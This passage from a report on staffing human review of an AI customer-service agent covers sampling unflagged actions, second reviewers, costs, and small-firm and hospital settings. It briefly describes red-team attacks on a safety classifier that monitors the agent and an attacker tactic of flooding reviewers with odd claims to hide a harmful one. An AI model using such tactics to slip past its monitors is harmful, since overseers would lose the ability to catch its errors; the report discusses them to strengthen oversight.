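The sample is more useful as a measurement. Chang and Zhang show that, without assumptions about the screening, the only way to determine how many bad items it missed is to check items it didn't select. But the measurement takes time. Even if the assessors recognise every harmful action they see, there is a 37% chance that they will find none in 25 days, so a month without one is weak evidence that the screening misses few. After 250 days they would have found about ten, which gives an estimate of 4 missed actions a day, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 7.

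Sampling stops more harm when errors are common. In Chang and Zhang's invented example, AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 conference papers to human experts and miss at least 150 acceptable papers among the other 800. A random check of 192 of those 800 would find at least 36 of the missed papers on average, more than another AI reviewer of the same kind could add. By contrast, only one in 4,900 of the refund agent's unflagged actions is harmful.

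*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates errors in American food-assistance payments, also finds that a programme depends less on its software if people read some unflagged cases. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of 100%, the number of jurisdictions that met the study's target fell from 21 to 17 if people read only flagged cases, and from 27 to 25 if they also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. But the simulation assumes that 80% of flags are real errors, compared with 4% for the refund agent, so its results don't carry over directly.

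The retailer may get more from its assessors if they also attack the classifier. In a two-week pilot described by Anthropic, Apollo Research shared a set of successful attacks on the auto mode classifier and recommended changes. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and the miss rate across the shared attacks and a set it had never seen fell from 12% to 7%. These were artificial attacks, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use, but a similar proportional improvement would reduce the retailer's unflagged harmful actions from 4 a day to between 2 and 3. By contrast, a sampled refund leads to only one correction unless somebody also finds the cause.

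### What review costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* reports that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of an agent performing a customer-service task in banking. An opinion article in The Business Times by an executive at the database company MongoDB, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, repeats the figure. Token charges, which are the fees for using the model, accounted for another 20% to 25%. These percentages exclude fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. McKinsey doesn't publish the number of banks behind the figure or the share of cases that people reviewed. For a different banking task, opening accounts for new customers, it expects experts to review 10% to 20% of the agent's runs.

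The retailer's reviewers read only 2% of actions, but their time can still be its largest variable cost. At a hypothetical wage of 30 euros an hour, the first review costs 600 euros a day. If the model costs two cents per action, or 400 euros a day, review makes up 60% of the total.

Review can be worth its cost even when the percentage is high. The retailer pays 75 euros for each harmful action that the first reviewer stops, which is a good price if such an action costs 300 euros on average. The second reviewer costs another 588 euros a day. If her misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, each harmful action she stops costs 147 euros, which is still worthwhile. If their misses overlap as much as the Dutch radiologists' did, she stops only one a day, at a cost of 588 euros. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which would make the second reviewer less worthwhile.

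In other fields, catching an error can be valuable enough to justify much more review. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, which covered 28,636 women, double reading found 148 cancers and single reading found 137, a gain of one cancer for about every 2,600 mammograms read a second time. A health service may consider this good value, but no retailer would pay for 2,600 second readings to save 240 euros.

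Disagreements between reviewers can make a second review look more useful than it is. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* cites a study of abdominal scans in which the second reader's report differed in 17% of cases but treatment changed in only 3%. The retailer should therefore count the refunds whose outcome the second review improved.

The retailer could get the same benefit more cheaply. If a better approval screen raised the first reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 75%, she would stop 4 more harmful actions. That is as many as a second reviewer would stop with a 50% catch rate and misses unrelated to the first reviewer's. McKinsey recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler. If an automatic comparison with the courier's record cleared half of the 384 harmless flags without clearing a harmful one,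 the remaining 208 flags would take 10.4 hours to review instead of 20. The retailer would have to test the comparison, because it could also clear bad refunds.

### A small firm without a review team

An online shop with six employees uses the same kind of agent for 200 actions a day, a hundredth of the retailer's volume. At the same rates, the shop gets 4 flags a day, which take 12 minutes to read. The founder owns the business, set up the agent and answers customers, so she has to make almost every decision.

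She can first remove the kinds of action she can't review well. If the payment software can only refund the original card, up to the order price and a daily total, nobody has to judge refunds to new cards during the day. A customer whose card has expired then has to wait for a person.

Those exceptions could go to the bookkeeper, who doesn't answer customers and already compares payments with orders. He isn't fully independent, since he depends on the founder for his job, but he looks at different records and may notice what she misses. When one of them is away, the other shouldn't take over both roles without a limit. The shop can hold exceptional refunds for a day or two instead.

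Random sampling is almost useless at this size. A 1% sample would contain about two unflagged actions a day and a harmful one about every seven years. The shop's outside accountant could instead compare the whole month's refund ledger with the orders and bank records. She would find double payments and repeated accounts without needing to see customers' messages, but she wouldn't find a believable false claim. For larger changes, such as letting the agent pay suppliers, the shop can buy a few days of outside testing. If it can't afford that, it should probably keep making those payments by hand.

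### A hospital with sensitive records

Suppose a hospital's agent moves appointments, sends test results to patients and prepares repeat prescriptions. Holding an action is no longer a reliable default, because a delayed prescription can hurt someone as badly as a wrong one. Each class of urgent action therefore needs a named clinician and a deputy on every shift, and a way to do the task without the agent.

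The clinical department is the application owner here, and its knowledge matters more than the customer-service manager's. A pharmacist should approve a prescription that differs from the last one, and a doctor who knows the case should decide whether a worrying result can go out as a message. The agent can move a routine check-up by a week without approval. The department also has conflicts of interest, so if the agent proposes early discharges, the manager who needs the beds shouldn't approve them.

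An internal patient-safety team can do the second review, since its members already work under the hospital's confidentiality rules. They should still open only the records a case requires. An outside party can do most of its work with invented patients. When its assessors need real cases, they can read them at the hospital, because a rare diagnosis and a date may identify someone even without a name.

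Hospitals often have a second person check a drug dose. Cymek cites interview studies in which staff said that double checks can weaken individual responsibility, get skipped under time pressure and lead people to defer to a senior colleague. In Cymek's experiment with visible marks, people who saw a partner's marks spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while people who went first spent 8.9 seconds. The second pharmacist could calculate the dose before seeing the agent's figure or the first pharmacist's. This precaution is sensible but unproven, because pairs with visible marks found about as many letters as pairs without them.

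When specialists are scarce, other staff can do some of the second readings. Duijm and colleagues concluded that two radiographers may replace the second radiologist where radiologists are in short supply. A hospital might likewise train pharmacy technicians to check the agent's prescriptions against a list and pass only the ones they question to a pharmacist. It should first test whether the technicians find different errors and how many false alarms they add.

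### When to assign the work again

McKinsey reports that agents in live use often need adjustments every couple of days, too often to repeat the whole procedure each time. The retailer could review the table every quarter and redo the affected rows sooner if:

- the agent gets a new tool, a higher limit or a new kind of customer
- a new model, prompt or classifier changes the number or type of flags
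- a reviewer's catch rate falls, or planted cases show that another group is better at that class
- a reviewer gains a stake in the result, for example through a new bonus or a sales contract
- a harmful action gets through because the assigned reviewer lacked a record or the knowledge to recognise it
- a new law or contract changes who may see the data.

Some triggers need a numerical threshold, or people will argue about whether they have been met while the queue grows. Reviewing the flags takes 20 of the 24 hours in three eight-hour shifts, which leaves four hours for breaks, questions and busy periods. At 480 flags a day, reviewing takes all 24 hours. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. Above that load, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. An attacker may also overload the reviewers by sending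 dozens of odd claims to hide one. Turan has modelled this tactic but not tested it on people.

The retailer already expects the outside sample to include one harmful action every 25 days. If nothing had changed, four in 25 days would happen only about 2% of the time, so finding four would be a good reason to examine the classifier and ask who should read the cases it misses.

Good results can also justify less human review. If customer service has refused none of 3,000 flagged refunds under 50 euros, and planted cases show that its staff were paying attention, the retailer can probably let software decide these refunds. It should still send a small random share to people, as Reid and colleagues suggest, so that reviewers keep the skill they will need when the agent starts making a new kind of mistake.
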